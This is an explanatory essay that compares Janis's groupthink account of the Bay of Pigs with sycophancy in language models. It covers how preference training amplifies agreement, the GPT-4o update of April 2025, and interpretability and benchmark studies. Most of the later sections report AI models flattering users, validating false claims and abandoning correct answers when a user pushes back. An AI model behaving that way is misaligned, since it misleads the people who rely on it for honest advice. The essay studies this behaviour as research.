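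Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, learned of the plan from outside Kennedy's circle. His memorandum of 31 March to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, which Teaching American History in Maryland reprints in part, called the operation a grave mistake. Bowles acknowledged that many able people had become emotionally involved in its success, but he didn't think the government should go ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". Edward R. Murrow, who ran the government's information agency, and Roger Hilsman, Rusk's intelligence chief, also objected strongly. According to Janis, Rusk passed on none of these objections to the group.

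Rusk had his own doubts about the plan he appeared to be protecting. On the evening of 4 April, Kennedy met his advisers at the State Department and brought along J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who spoke against the invasion. According to Gray's notes, Rusk also opposed it, while McNamara and two others approved. When Kennedy asked him again two days later, Rusk replied that the plan was as good as anyone could devise and that they should turn to other questions, such as what to do if the exiles called for help. Gray's notes of that exchange, which are in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, don't give a reason for Rusk's change of answer.

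The best-documented doubter was Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff. In his memorandum to Kennedy of 11 February, he warned that everyone would blame the United States, however well it disguised the operation, and that this would waste the new president's goodwill abroad. In the same memorandum, he suggested ways of making the invasion look better, including tricking Castro into attacking first. A month later, an order published by the State Department as *National Security Action Memorandum No. 31* (1961) made him responsible for a white paper on Cuba. The department released the paper on 3 April, two weeks before the landing, so one of the plan's main critics had helped to write the public case against Castro.

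At the decisive meeting, probably the one on 4 April, Kennedy asked each person to vote for or against the plan. Janis points out that Kennedy didn't call on Schlesinger, the one man in the room he knew had serious misgivings. According to the published record, Kennedy did ask Schlesinger what he thought after the meeting, though Janis leaves this out. Schlesinger felt he had answered badly, so he wrote a longer reply the next day.

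Schlesinger narrowly opposed the invasion in that reply. He argued that one landing wouldn't topple Castro, that a long civil war would follow, and that the United States might be drawn in step by step until it sent the Marines. Even he didn't expect a defeat within days. He also thought that calling the invasion off would look like a failure of nerve and would disappoint the exiles, but on balance he judged that the risks of the operation "slightly outweigh the risks of abandonment". Janis describes Schlesinger's objections as strong, but a president who wanted to go ahead could easily have read them as a close call.

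By 10 April Schlesinger was writing about how to manage the consequences. Under the heading "Protection of the President", he advised that subordinates should tell any necessary lies. He also saw merit in Rusk's suggestion that someone else make the final decision in Kennedy's absence, so that this person could take the blame if things went terribly wrong.

In the best-known scene in Janis's account, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party for Kennedy's wife, Ethel, and asked why he opposed the plan. Kennedy heard him out, then told him that he might be right or wrong but that the president had made up his mind, and added, "Don't push it any further." If the party was held on Ethel's birthday, 11 April, Schlesinger had already stopped pressing his objections, at least in writing.

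### Janis's chain from a close group to a bad decision

Janis got the idea of groupthink while teaching a seminar on small groups, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*. He had read about the Bay of Pigs and wondered whether Kennedy's advisers had behaved like the ordinary groups he studied. His theory has four links, each of which is supposed to lead to the next.

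The chain starts with conditions that make a group vulnerable. Janis thought the group had to be fairly close, but that closeness was not enough. He added faults in how the group is organised: isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a preferred answer, no regular method for making decisions, and members with similar backgrounds. A stressful situation makes the group more vulnerable, especially if nobody hopes to find a better solution than the leader's. Kennedy's group had several of these problems. Secrecy kept experts out, and McNamara told the Taylor inquiry that it also kept people from putting decisions in writing.

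These conditions make members seek agreement, which appears as eight symptoms. Janis illustrates seven of them with examples from the Bay of Pigs. He illustrates the eighth, rationalisation, mainly with Vietnam, so the example here comes from the inquiry.

| Symptom | Before the Bay of Pigs |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The group believed it could hide the American role even after news of the plan had leaked. |
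| Rationalising away warnings | Officials told themselves that a beaten force could always become guerrillas. |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Fulbright finished stating his misgivings, and Kennedy went on to the next item without asking for reactions. |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Advisers assumed that Castro had a feeble air force and a weak army, and wasn't clever enough to put down an uprising. |
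| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as somebody raised it. |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger asked no more than "a few timid questions" at the meetings. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members took silence for agreement, although Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara were making quite different assumptions. |
| Mindguards | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, and Rusk kept outsiders' objections from the group. |

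A mindguard is Janis's term for a member who keeps unwelcome information from the leader or the group.

In the third link, the symptoms lead to faulty procedure. The group considers only a few options, often just two, and doesn't reconsider its first choice when it learns of new risks. It doesn't look for overlooked advantages in the options it rejected, makes little use of its own organisation's experts, and welcomes facts that support the plan while ignoring others. It also fails to prepare for setbacks. The hurried look at Zapata and the failure to study the swamp are examples of this faulty procedure. The final link is the poor decision.

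The published papers support some rows of the table better than others. McNamara's interview is striking evidence of an illusion of unanimity. He told the inquiry that there "wasn't any person in the room that didn't approve the plan", although Rusk, by Gray's account, had opposed it at the meeting of 4 April, a month earlier. But Janis overstates how far the group believed that the American role could be hidden. On 6 April Kennedy recognised that people would accuse the United States, and he wanted only to make its denial more plausible. Not everyone accepted the CIA's low opinion of Castro's air force, either. The Joint Chiefs had warned in February that the air strikes could fail if the Cubans had jets, and the Cubans did have a few.

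### The tame critic in Johnson's circle

A group can also suppress a doubt while letting someone voice it at every meeting. Janis found this in the "Tuesday Cabinet", the group that discussed the Vietnam War with President Lyndon Johnson over lunch. Janis relied on James Thomson, a historian who had served in the government at the time and who said that the group "domesticated" its dissenters. A doubter was welcome as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge the basic assumptions behind earlier decisions.

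One such domesticated dissenter was Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson, who would greet him at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The joke was friendly, but after it everyone knew what Moyers was about to say and had permission to discount it. Johnson could feel that he had heard the other side. A leader who counts the critics in the room would miss this problem, because the critic is there and speaks but can't question whether the war should be fought at all.

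### How the theory has held up

Groupthink quickly became one of the most popular ideas in social science, but the evidence for it built up much more slowly. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, or roughly one a year.

Some of the early studies were encouraging. James Esser, a psychologist at Lamar University, described them in a review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998). In one, Philip Tetlock compared leaders' public statements about decisions that Janis had classed as groupthink with statements about two that Janis thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. The leaders in the groupthink cases talked about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that they would be more negative about their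 opponents, but they weren't. However, a leader may simplify a policy for the public that he discussed subtly in private.

In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues tried a more thorough method. Using books and articles about ten decisions, they sorted a standard set of descriptions by how well each fitted the group as the writers portrayed it, then compared the results with the pattern Janis's theory predicted. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven decisions he had analysed. But when the researchers tested the causal links in his theory, they found that the search for agreement was strongly connected with faults in the group's organisation and procedure, and only weakly with closeness and stress. The method also depends on writers who knew how each decision had turned out and may have described the failures accordingly.

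Experiments point in a similar direction. In several of the studies Esser reviewed, groups whose leaders pushed a preferred answer considered fewer options or mentioned fewer facts. The closeness of the group mattered very little, and when it did matter, it often had the opposite of the effect Janis predicted. Carrie Leana found more self-censorship in groups that weren't close. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between closeness and the quality of decisions. This is a serious problem for Janis's theory, in which groupthink starts with closeness.

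Esser also discusses a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, who asked whether members of each group had come to believe in the plan or had merely gone along with it in public. In most of the cases he classed as groupthink, they believed in it. But at the Bay of Pigs and in Johnson's decisions on Vietnam, he found that some had gone along without being convinced. This raises the question of whether the Bay of Pigs fits Janis's definition of groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts without intending to. Schlesinger knew he had doubts and wrote them down. In this respect he was closer to a courtier than to a true believer, though he was protecting his place in a discussion rather than his life or his salary.

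The experimental result most damaging to Janis's theory came from Won-Woo Park in 2000. He had participants play roles in a group decision and tested 23 predictions drawn from the theory. Two received significant support, seven came out significantly in the opposite direction, and 14 showed no significant effect. Park concluded that the theory was only partially correct. In *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (2022), the management scholar Ramon Aldag argues that this conclusion was much too kind.

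Aldag and Sally Fuller had already argued in 1998 that groupthink had survived through faith and hindsight rather than evidence. Aldag's essay adds that the theory is "a really good story", with vivid examples that people enjoy repeating. Once everyone believes it, readers find supporting research unremarkable and treat contrary research as heresy. Its defenders have also changed the theory whenever a part of it failed, so the name now covers almost anything that goes wrong before a bad decision. Janis himself was stricter, requiring practically all the symptoms to be present, along with the earlier conditions and the faulty procedure, and few cases meet that standard.

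Defenders of the theory can fairly answer some of this criticism. People playing roles in a laboratory for an hour don't face the loss of a war or the disapproval of old friends, and Janis limited his theory to groups under great stress, as Aldag accepts. But this reply only excuses the theory's failures in the tests without providing evidence that it is right, and defenders who use it can't also cite the experiments that came out well. Esser thought in 1998 that it was too early to judge the theory and that its main value had been in prompting new ideas. Turner and Pratkanis said more bluntly that no study had confirmed the complete chain.

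The parts of the theory that have held up are older than the word "groupthink". In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines alongside others who had secretly agreed to give wrong answers, and many went along despite what they could see. In the early 1930s Richard Schanck described "pluralistic ignorance", in which each person who disagrees thinks he is the only one and so keeps quiet. Aldag doesn't dispute these findings. There is good evidence that people yield to a group, and reasonable evidence that a leader who pushes an answer narrows the discussion, but nobody has shown that a group's closeness causes eight symptoms that then ruin its decision.

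### Kennedy's political risks

Roderick Kramer, who studied organisations at Stanford, re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision in 1998 using declassified records, oral histories and memoirs that hadn't been available to Janis. He argued that the wish to keep the group together mattered much less than Janis had claimed. He thought Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, and above all wanted to avoid political losses and damage to his reputation. Kramer thought the same was true of Johnson and Vietnam.

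Much in the published papers fits this. McNamara gave the Taylor inquiry three reasons for going ahead with an operation he considered marginal. Bringing the exiles home would have suggested that the United States was unwilling to help others fight communism. He also thought there might never be another chance to overthrow Castro without using Americans, and that if the landing failed, the exiles could fight on as guerrillas, so the world wouldn't see a total defeat. Two of these reasons are largely about appearances. On 6 April, Kennedy asked whether an early air strike would give warning of the invasion, how late he could cancel, and what he could do with the exiles if he did. He ended the meeting by asking for everything possible to be done to make the invasion appear Cuban.

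*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests another rival explanation, that members of Kennedy's group tried to outdo one another in taking extreme action against an enemy. Some advisers may have felt this pressure, but the explanation fits less well because Kennedy kept asking for a smaller and quieter operation. On 4 April he still preferred to land the exiles in groups of 200 to 250, and a CIA colonel replied that Castro would eliminate them one by one.

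That exchange exposed the plan's central flaw. Any force large enough to win would be too obviously American for the United States to disown. When the inquiry asked McNamara whether officials had clearly understood this conflict between success and deniability, he answered, "Not really." They had spent weeks working on how to hide the American role, and each improvement in secrecy made defeat more likely.

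Kennedy was asking how to carry out the invasion without getting the blame, and most of his advisers accepted that question and helped him answer it. Bowles challenged the question itself, but his memorandum went no further than Rusk. Schlesinger also challenged it on 5 April, when he doubted that the government should do something merely because it seemed committed to it, but five days later he was helping to protect the president from the consequences. By the end, the advisers were raising so many objections to details that Kennedy could reasonably have thought they were testing the plan.

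Kramer and Janis may both be partly right. Turner and Pratkanis place Kramer among the scholars who want to rebuild the theory rather than abandon it, since a leader's wish to keep political power could itself push a group towards agreement. We can't tell from one decision how much each cause contributed. Robert Kennedy's warning supports either account because he asked for loyalty, but to the president's decision rather than to good feeling within the group.

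If Janis is right that people suppress doubts to preserve the warmth of a close group, the main cause is missing when a commander consults a language model alone, and calling the result groupthink is just a loose analogy. If Kramer is right, the president's account of what he had to decide mattered more than the group, and a single agreeable adviser can defer to such an account just as well. The experiments on leaders who push an answer give Kramer's side some support. So does Philip Zimbardo, the Stanford psychologist, who told the Yale Alumni Magazine that the theory had revealed how leaders sway a group simply by letting their views be known. A commander does the same by stating a view in a request to the model. Asking "How do I make Friday work with two days of fuel?" goes further, because a helpful answer need never consider whether to go on Friday.

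## How training leads a language model to agree

The leading explanation for why the model endorsed Friday is preference training, which can turn a slight bias toward agreement in people's choices into a strong habit in the model. A courtier's hope of promotion and a group member's wish to keep old friends happy don't apply to a model.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A model could give the commander who is "inclined to go on Friday" either an endorsement or a warning. The endorsement calls the plan sound and mentions fuel near the end, while the warning opens with the fuel shortage. Suppose 55 out of 100 people prefer the endorsement. Sensible people could prefer it because it sounds more supportive and few of them will check the annex.

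The reward model turns these choices into scores. Under the usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Here the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 in favour of the endorsement.

The developers then train the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before. In the idealised version that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the training pushes. With only two answers, this multiplies the odds of an endorsement by (55/45)^β:

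| Training pressure (β) | Endorsements, starting from 50% | Endorsements, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

These values of β are only illustrations, but they show how 55 votes out of 100 can produce a model that endorses the plan nearly every time. A model that already gave the right answer almost every time before training is much harder to spoil. If it endorsed such plans only once in a thousand answers, a β of 10 would raise that to about seven in a thousand.

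Agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower on average, if it loses one by a wide margin. Suppose people compare the endorsement with ten different warnings. They prefer the endorsement to nine of them by 55 to 45, but they prefer the tenth, which sets out the fuel arithmetic clearly, by 95 to 5. The warnings then score about 0.11 higher on average, so training makes the model warn more often.

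*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. The researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model produce several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training therefore discouraged agreement with the user's mistake on most questions, but encouraged it on a large minority.

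### The first evidence

Ethan Perez and colleagues brought the problem to researchers' attention in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave language models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, each preceded by an invented user's introduction. In one introduction, quoted by Batzner and colleagues, the user is a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT. The models tended to pick the answer that such a user would favour, and larger models did so more often. Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human preferences were responsible.

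Invented biographies and multiple-choice questions don't resemble how people normally use chatbots, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five commercial assistants on more ordinary requests in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. One model's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user said they were unsure of it. The assistants also discussed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's if the user attributed it to her, although they could name the real author when asked.

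Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a collection of human choices that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and worked out which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

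In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive endorsement of the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Human raters, working without internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not stated the mistaken beliefs themselves, so vanity is a poor explanation for their choices. They were misled by persuasive writing on subjects they didn't know well.

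The results only partly fit the theory. Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. Sycophancy was also present before this stage of training began, so the earlier stages, in which a model learns from existing text and example answers, probably contributed to it.

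### How much people really prefer agreement

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement may partly be a preference for correct answers. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded answers in three collections of human choices, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved support.

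In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. It won about as often in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, whose annotators are in five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. But on false claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

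Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. It does, but even a weak preference can do harm, as the invented 55-to-45 vote shows. A model may also learn to agree in general from cases where agreement was right. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they couldn't check.

The researchers also tested another route, which needs no human rater. Developers increasingly use an AI judge to score answers against written criteria. When the researchers had Claude Opus write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, and on criteria for their opposites. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases with the first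 set and 36.9% with the second. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random had mixed effects. Still, a reasonable-sounding instruction to be supportive can teach a model to agree even if nobody wanted that.

The largest effect they measured came from adding a profile of the user to the request, which happens after training. Many chatbots now keep such a profile and add it to each request. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points across the 14 models tested. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Training may have made the models sensitive to such details, but how much they agree also depends on what the request contains.

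### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training gone wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

The first and shorter one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

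OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account gives figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

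Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may encourage sycophancy because the person rating the answer is usually the person who stated the view. Someone who believes a false claim will tend to find an answer that agrees with it correct as well as pleasant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people.

The update passed most of its checks:

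- Automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Safety tests focused mainly on harm that a malicious user might cause, and none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy.
- Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though what worried several of them was its tone and style.

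OpenAI launched the update on good test results even though a few people were uneasy, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers. The new reward signal measured the same thing, so a model that had learned to please would pass the trial.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

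OpenAI then said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when users liked the model, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to try some updates first on volunteers. It also announced more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. The Meta results suggest that personalisation is a risky way to reduce sycophancy, although choosing a personality is different from giving the model a profile of the user. OpenAI itself had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

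### Whether the model "knows better"

The deputy knew that the fuel was short. Researchers have looked for something comparable inside language models whose workings are open to inspection.

A model processes a request through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers it receives from the layer below. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven fairly small models exam questions along with a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. The researchers then worked out which answer a model would have given if it had stopped at each layer. In a 32-layer version of Llama, the early layers favoured neither answer. The later layers came to favour the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, but when it did, the model moved toward the user's answer from around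 layer 16 and preferred it to the correct one by about layer 19.

To test whether the late layers caused the sycophancy, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal state at layer 32 from a run without the opinion and inserted it into a run with it. Sycophancy fell by 36%. The reverse swap made the model sycophantic on 47% of questions that contained no opinion. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because layer 32 is the last layer and replacing its contents is close to replacing the answer.

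The paper's measurements show that when the user's opinion is present, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" at any layer. It can answer correctly when nobody states a view, but unlike the deputy, it has not settled on the truth before it responds. The paper describes the user's opinion as overriding learned knowledge, which wrongly suggests that the model finds the right answer and then suppresses it.

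*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives stronger evidence of the deputy's kind of knowledge. Pandey studied attention heads, small components that carry information between parts of a text, in twelve open models. He ranked each model's heads twice, first by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong beliefs. In the typical model, about two-thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings. When he disabled the shared heads in one small model, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81% while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, which suggests the heads had been reducing the model's sycophancy.

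Pandey also compared two versions of a large Llama model that differed only in their later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but most of the shared attention heads remained. He concludes that such models detect the error and agree anyway, and that training changes how they respond to it.

"Register" is a better word here than "know", because Pandey shows that a signal separating true claims from false ones is present and affects the answer, but says he isn't claiming intent. A stronger signal can outweigh this one without the model having reached a conclusion and hidden it, which would also fit Wang's results. When Pandey tested matters of opinion, many of the same heads were active but carried an unrelated signal. The finding therefore applies much better to factual claims, such as "the depot holds four days of fuel", than to opinions, such as "we should go on Friday".

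### Agreement as ordinary updating

All of this work assumes that models treat the user differently from other sources of information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that researchers have overrated the user's role. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in a prompt, which they must do to use a document or accept a correction. On this view, factual sycophancy happens when a model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence.

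The researchers asked four advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. They varied only who made the claim. The models followed it more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of past accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the source's. The user still had some extra influence, since an unsupported claim was more effective coming from the user than from a neutral third party.

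These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that it made almost no difference whether users called themselves novices or experts. The newer models are far more capable, which may explain the discrepancy. Models may also give little weight to what users say about themselves but more to a description of an outside source.

The experiment most relevant to the comparison with courtiers varied who would read the models' answers. In one version, the researchers told the models that the user would see the answer and might reply. In the other, they said that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both versions, whereas a flatterer should have been swayed less when the user would not see the answer. The researchers checked that the models understood who would be reading and could act on that information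 when it mattered. However, they also told the models in both versions that only factual correctness counted, which may have removed some of the incentive to please the user.

To see whether sycophancy and updating depend on the same weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the researchers studied two smaller open models. In each, they found 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that seemed to support sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, while reading, coding and factual recall stayed close to normal. But the models also became less willing to accept claims from credible sources, including claims that would have corrected their mistakes. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of credible sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same ones. When they repeated the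 original search on fresh examples, 70–85% were the same, so the overlap between sycophancy and updating is large but far from complete.

The same trade-off appeared among the advanced models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the same suggestions came from a credible source, Opus accepted them only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. A model can therefore score well on a sycophancy test because it rarely accepts suggestions from any source.

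Shapira and colleagues' work is compatible with the explanation from preference training. Shapira also co-wrote *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which addresses a different question. Training could have taught a model to give users' claims too much weight, whoever is watching. The result with the private grader counts against the idea that the model adjusts its answer to win this user's approval. The argument covers only factual claims. The researchers found no consistent link between the weight given to users' claims and excessive praise or the validation of people's conduct, which may have other causes.

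### How far the comparison with people holds

Nobody has put courtiers, committees and language models through the same experiment, so any comparison has to be inferred from separate findings.

The model most resembles a deliberate flatterer in how it was rewarded. Prendergast's adviser slants his report toward his boss's opinion because she judges it by that opinion, and people who rate chatbots often judge answers the same way. In both cases, a better answer is available. But the deputy has to guess what the commander thinks, and he weighs the risks of being honest. The model receives the commander's view in writing, and its rewards came earlier, in training. The deputy would probably mention the fuel to an independent inspector in a confidential interview. The models in the private-grader experiment had much the same opportunity, but they still followed the user.

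That makes them look more like Janis's loyal group members, who absorbed their norm in the past and follow it without an audience. The preference for the right answer that never properly forms in Wang's models also resembles the council's half-formed worry about fuel. But a council member who has come to believe in the Friday operation will still believe in it next week and defend it to a sceptic. The model has no group to belong to and no settled belief that carries over from one user to another, so it will argue for Friday in one conversation and against it in the next if the second user leans the other way.

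Neither description explains why the weights that support sycophancy also help a model accept a good correction. The closest human parallel may be the two council members who trusted that their colleagues had dealt with the fuel. They treated other people's confidence as information, which is usually sensible, and were not flattering anyone. A model may likewise treat "I'm inclined to go on Friday" as a sign that the plan is sound, although the commander's leaning is no evidence of how much fuel is in the depot.

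If that is right, fear is the wrong thing to look for. A commander can make the deputy more honest by convincing him that telling the truth won't end his career. With the model, a more direct approach would be to ask about the plan without mentioning Friday's appeal.

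## How far models agree, and how that compares with people

A commander who has asked without mentioning a preference for Friday can also ask again with the preference included and compare the answers to the two matched prompts. Researchers make the same comparison thousands of times, but their figures for how often models give way range from under 10% to over 60%, largely because the tests measure different things.

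### A matched pair on sanctions

Suppose a minister wants to know whether sanctions would make a neighbouring country pull its troops back from the border. A researcher asks a model this yes-or-no question in 200 separate conversations, adding "I'm certain they will" in 100 of them and "I'm certain they won't" in the other 100. If the added statement had no effect, the model would answer yes about equally often in both sets.

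If the model answers yes 80 times in the first set and 40 times in the second, the simplest measure of sycophancy is the gap, 40 percentage points. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) uses the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, which here is log(0.80/0.40), or 0.30. A score of zero means the user's view made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model said yes ten times as often when the user leaned toward yes. A negative score means the model went against the user.

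The ratio depends on whether yeses or noes are counted. In the same 200 conversations, the model said no 60 times when the minister expected a no and 20 times when the minister expected a yes. Counting the noes gives log(0.60/0.20), or 0.48, from identical answers. Scores like these are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but they mean little on their own.

A third set of conversations, with no opinion in the request, shows how much each opinion changes the model's answers. If the model says yes 50 times in this set, the minister's optimism added 30 yeses and pessimism removed only 10, so optimism affected the model's predictions of success more than pessimism did.

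### Pushing back on a correct answer

In another kind of test, the user objects to the model's answer without giving a reason, as in the "Are you sure?" questions that Sharma and colleagues used. The researcher counts how often the model abandons a correct answer. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) extends this over several rounds, measuring accuracy after each one.

The most quoted figure from such tests is 58.2%, the rate of sycophancy that Aaron Fanous and colleagues reported in SycEval in 2025. The models they tested have since been replaced, and the figure was always easy to misread. According to *It agrees because you pushed back*, an online guide to the problem, the rate of harmful reversals was 14.66%, and in the rest of the 58.2% the model moved toward a correct answer. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that SycEval treats any change of answer as sycophancy, so it doesn't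 distinguish a model that accepts a valid correction from one that gives in to pressure.

### Scoring praise and validation

Researchers can't measure social sycophancy by counting the answers a model abandons, so they have graders score each reply for signs of flattery, validation or reluctance to disagree. Graders may also take off marks if a user mentions "my difficult coworker" and the reply accepts without question that the coworker is the difficult one. The grader is now usually another language model, as in *ELEPHANT*.

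Both flattery and tact can raise these scores. For *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite Reddit comments that told someone they were in the wrong. The model was asked to engage more with that person's side while keeping the verdict, and it kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments scored much higher on four common signs of social sycophancy. When 200 people compared original replies with their rewrites, they generally preferred the rewrites and thought the person would be more likely to listen to them. This was true even of participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong.

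So a high score may mean that a reply flattered someone or that it criticised them politely. Polite criticism is a valuable skill in a human adviser, and counsellors who had it would have made things easier for Machiavelli's prince.

### When moving toward the user is reasonable

Matched prompts can also make a reasonable change in the model's estimate look like flattery, because the minister may have information about the neighbour that the model lacks. Suppose the model gives sanctions a 50% chance of working, and ministers have been right in 60% of similar yes-or-no forecasts. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the minister's "yes" should raise the model's estimate to 60%. An estimate of 80% would give the minister's opinion much more weight than that record supports.

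Yes-or-no questions hide this distinction. A model whose estimate rises from 49% to 51% may switch from no to yes, which looks like a complete change of view. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked models for probabilities. The questions concerned how conversations such as negotiations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether people in a particular country would find actions acceptable.

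Each question came in three versions. The first included no opinion, the second added that a named stranger believed the outcome would happen, and the third replaced the stranger with "I". The change in the model's answer between the first two versions shows how much weight it gives to anyone's opinion. Any further change in the third version happens only because the opinion is the user's, and Atwell and colleagues count that further change as sycophancy.

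On a question where the model starts at 50%, the average shifts they measured would move GPT-4o mini to about 58% after a stranger's opinion and 60% after the user's. Most of the shift that would count as sycophancy in a simple matched pair was therefore a response to hearing any opinion at all. A small 3-billion-parameter Llama model would move to 48% after the stranger's opinion and 63% after the user's, so nearly all of its movement depended on who was speaking.

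The stranger in this test was identified only by a first name, whereas a real user might be a minister with good sources, whose opinion deserves some extra weight. The error can also run in the other direction, because mentioning one stranger's opinion without an opposing one may hint at what the user thinks, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge. The stranger's share may therefore include some sycophancy too.

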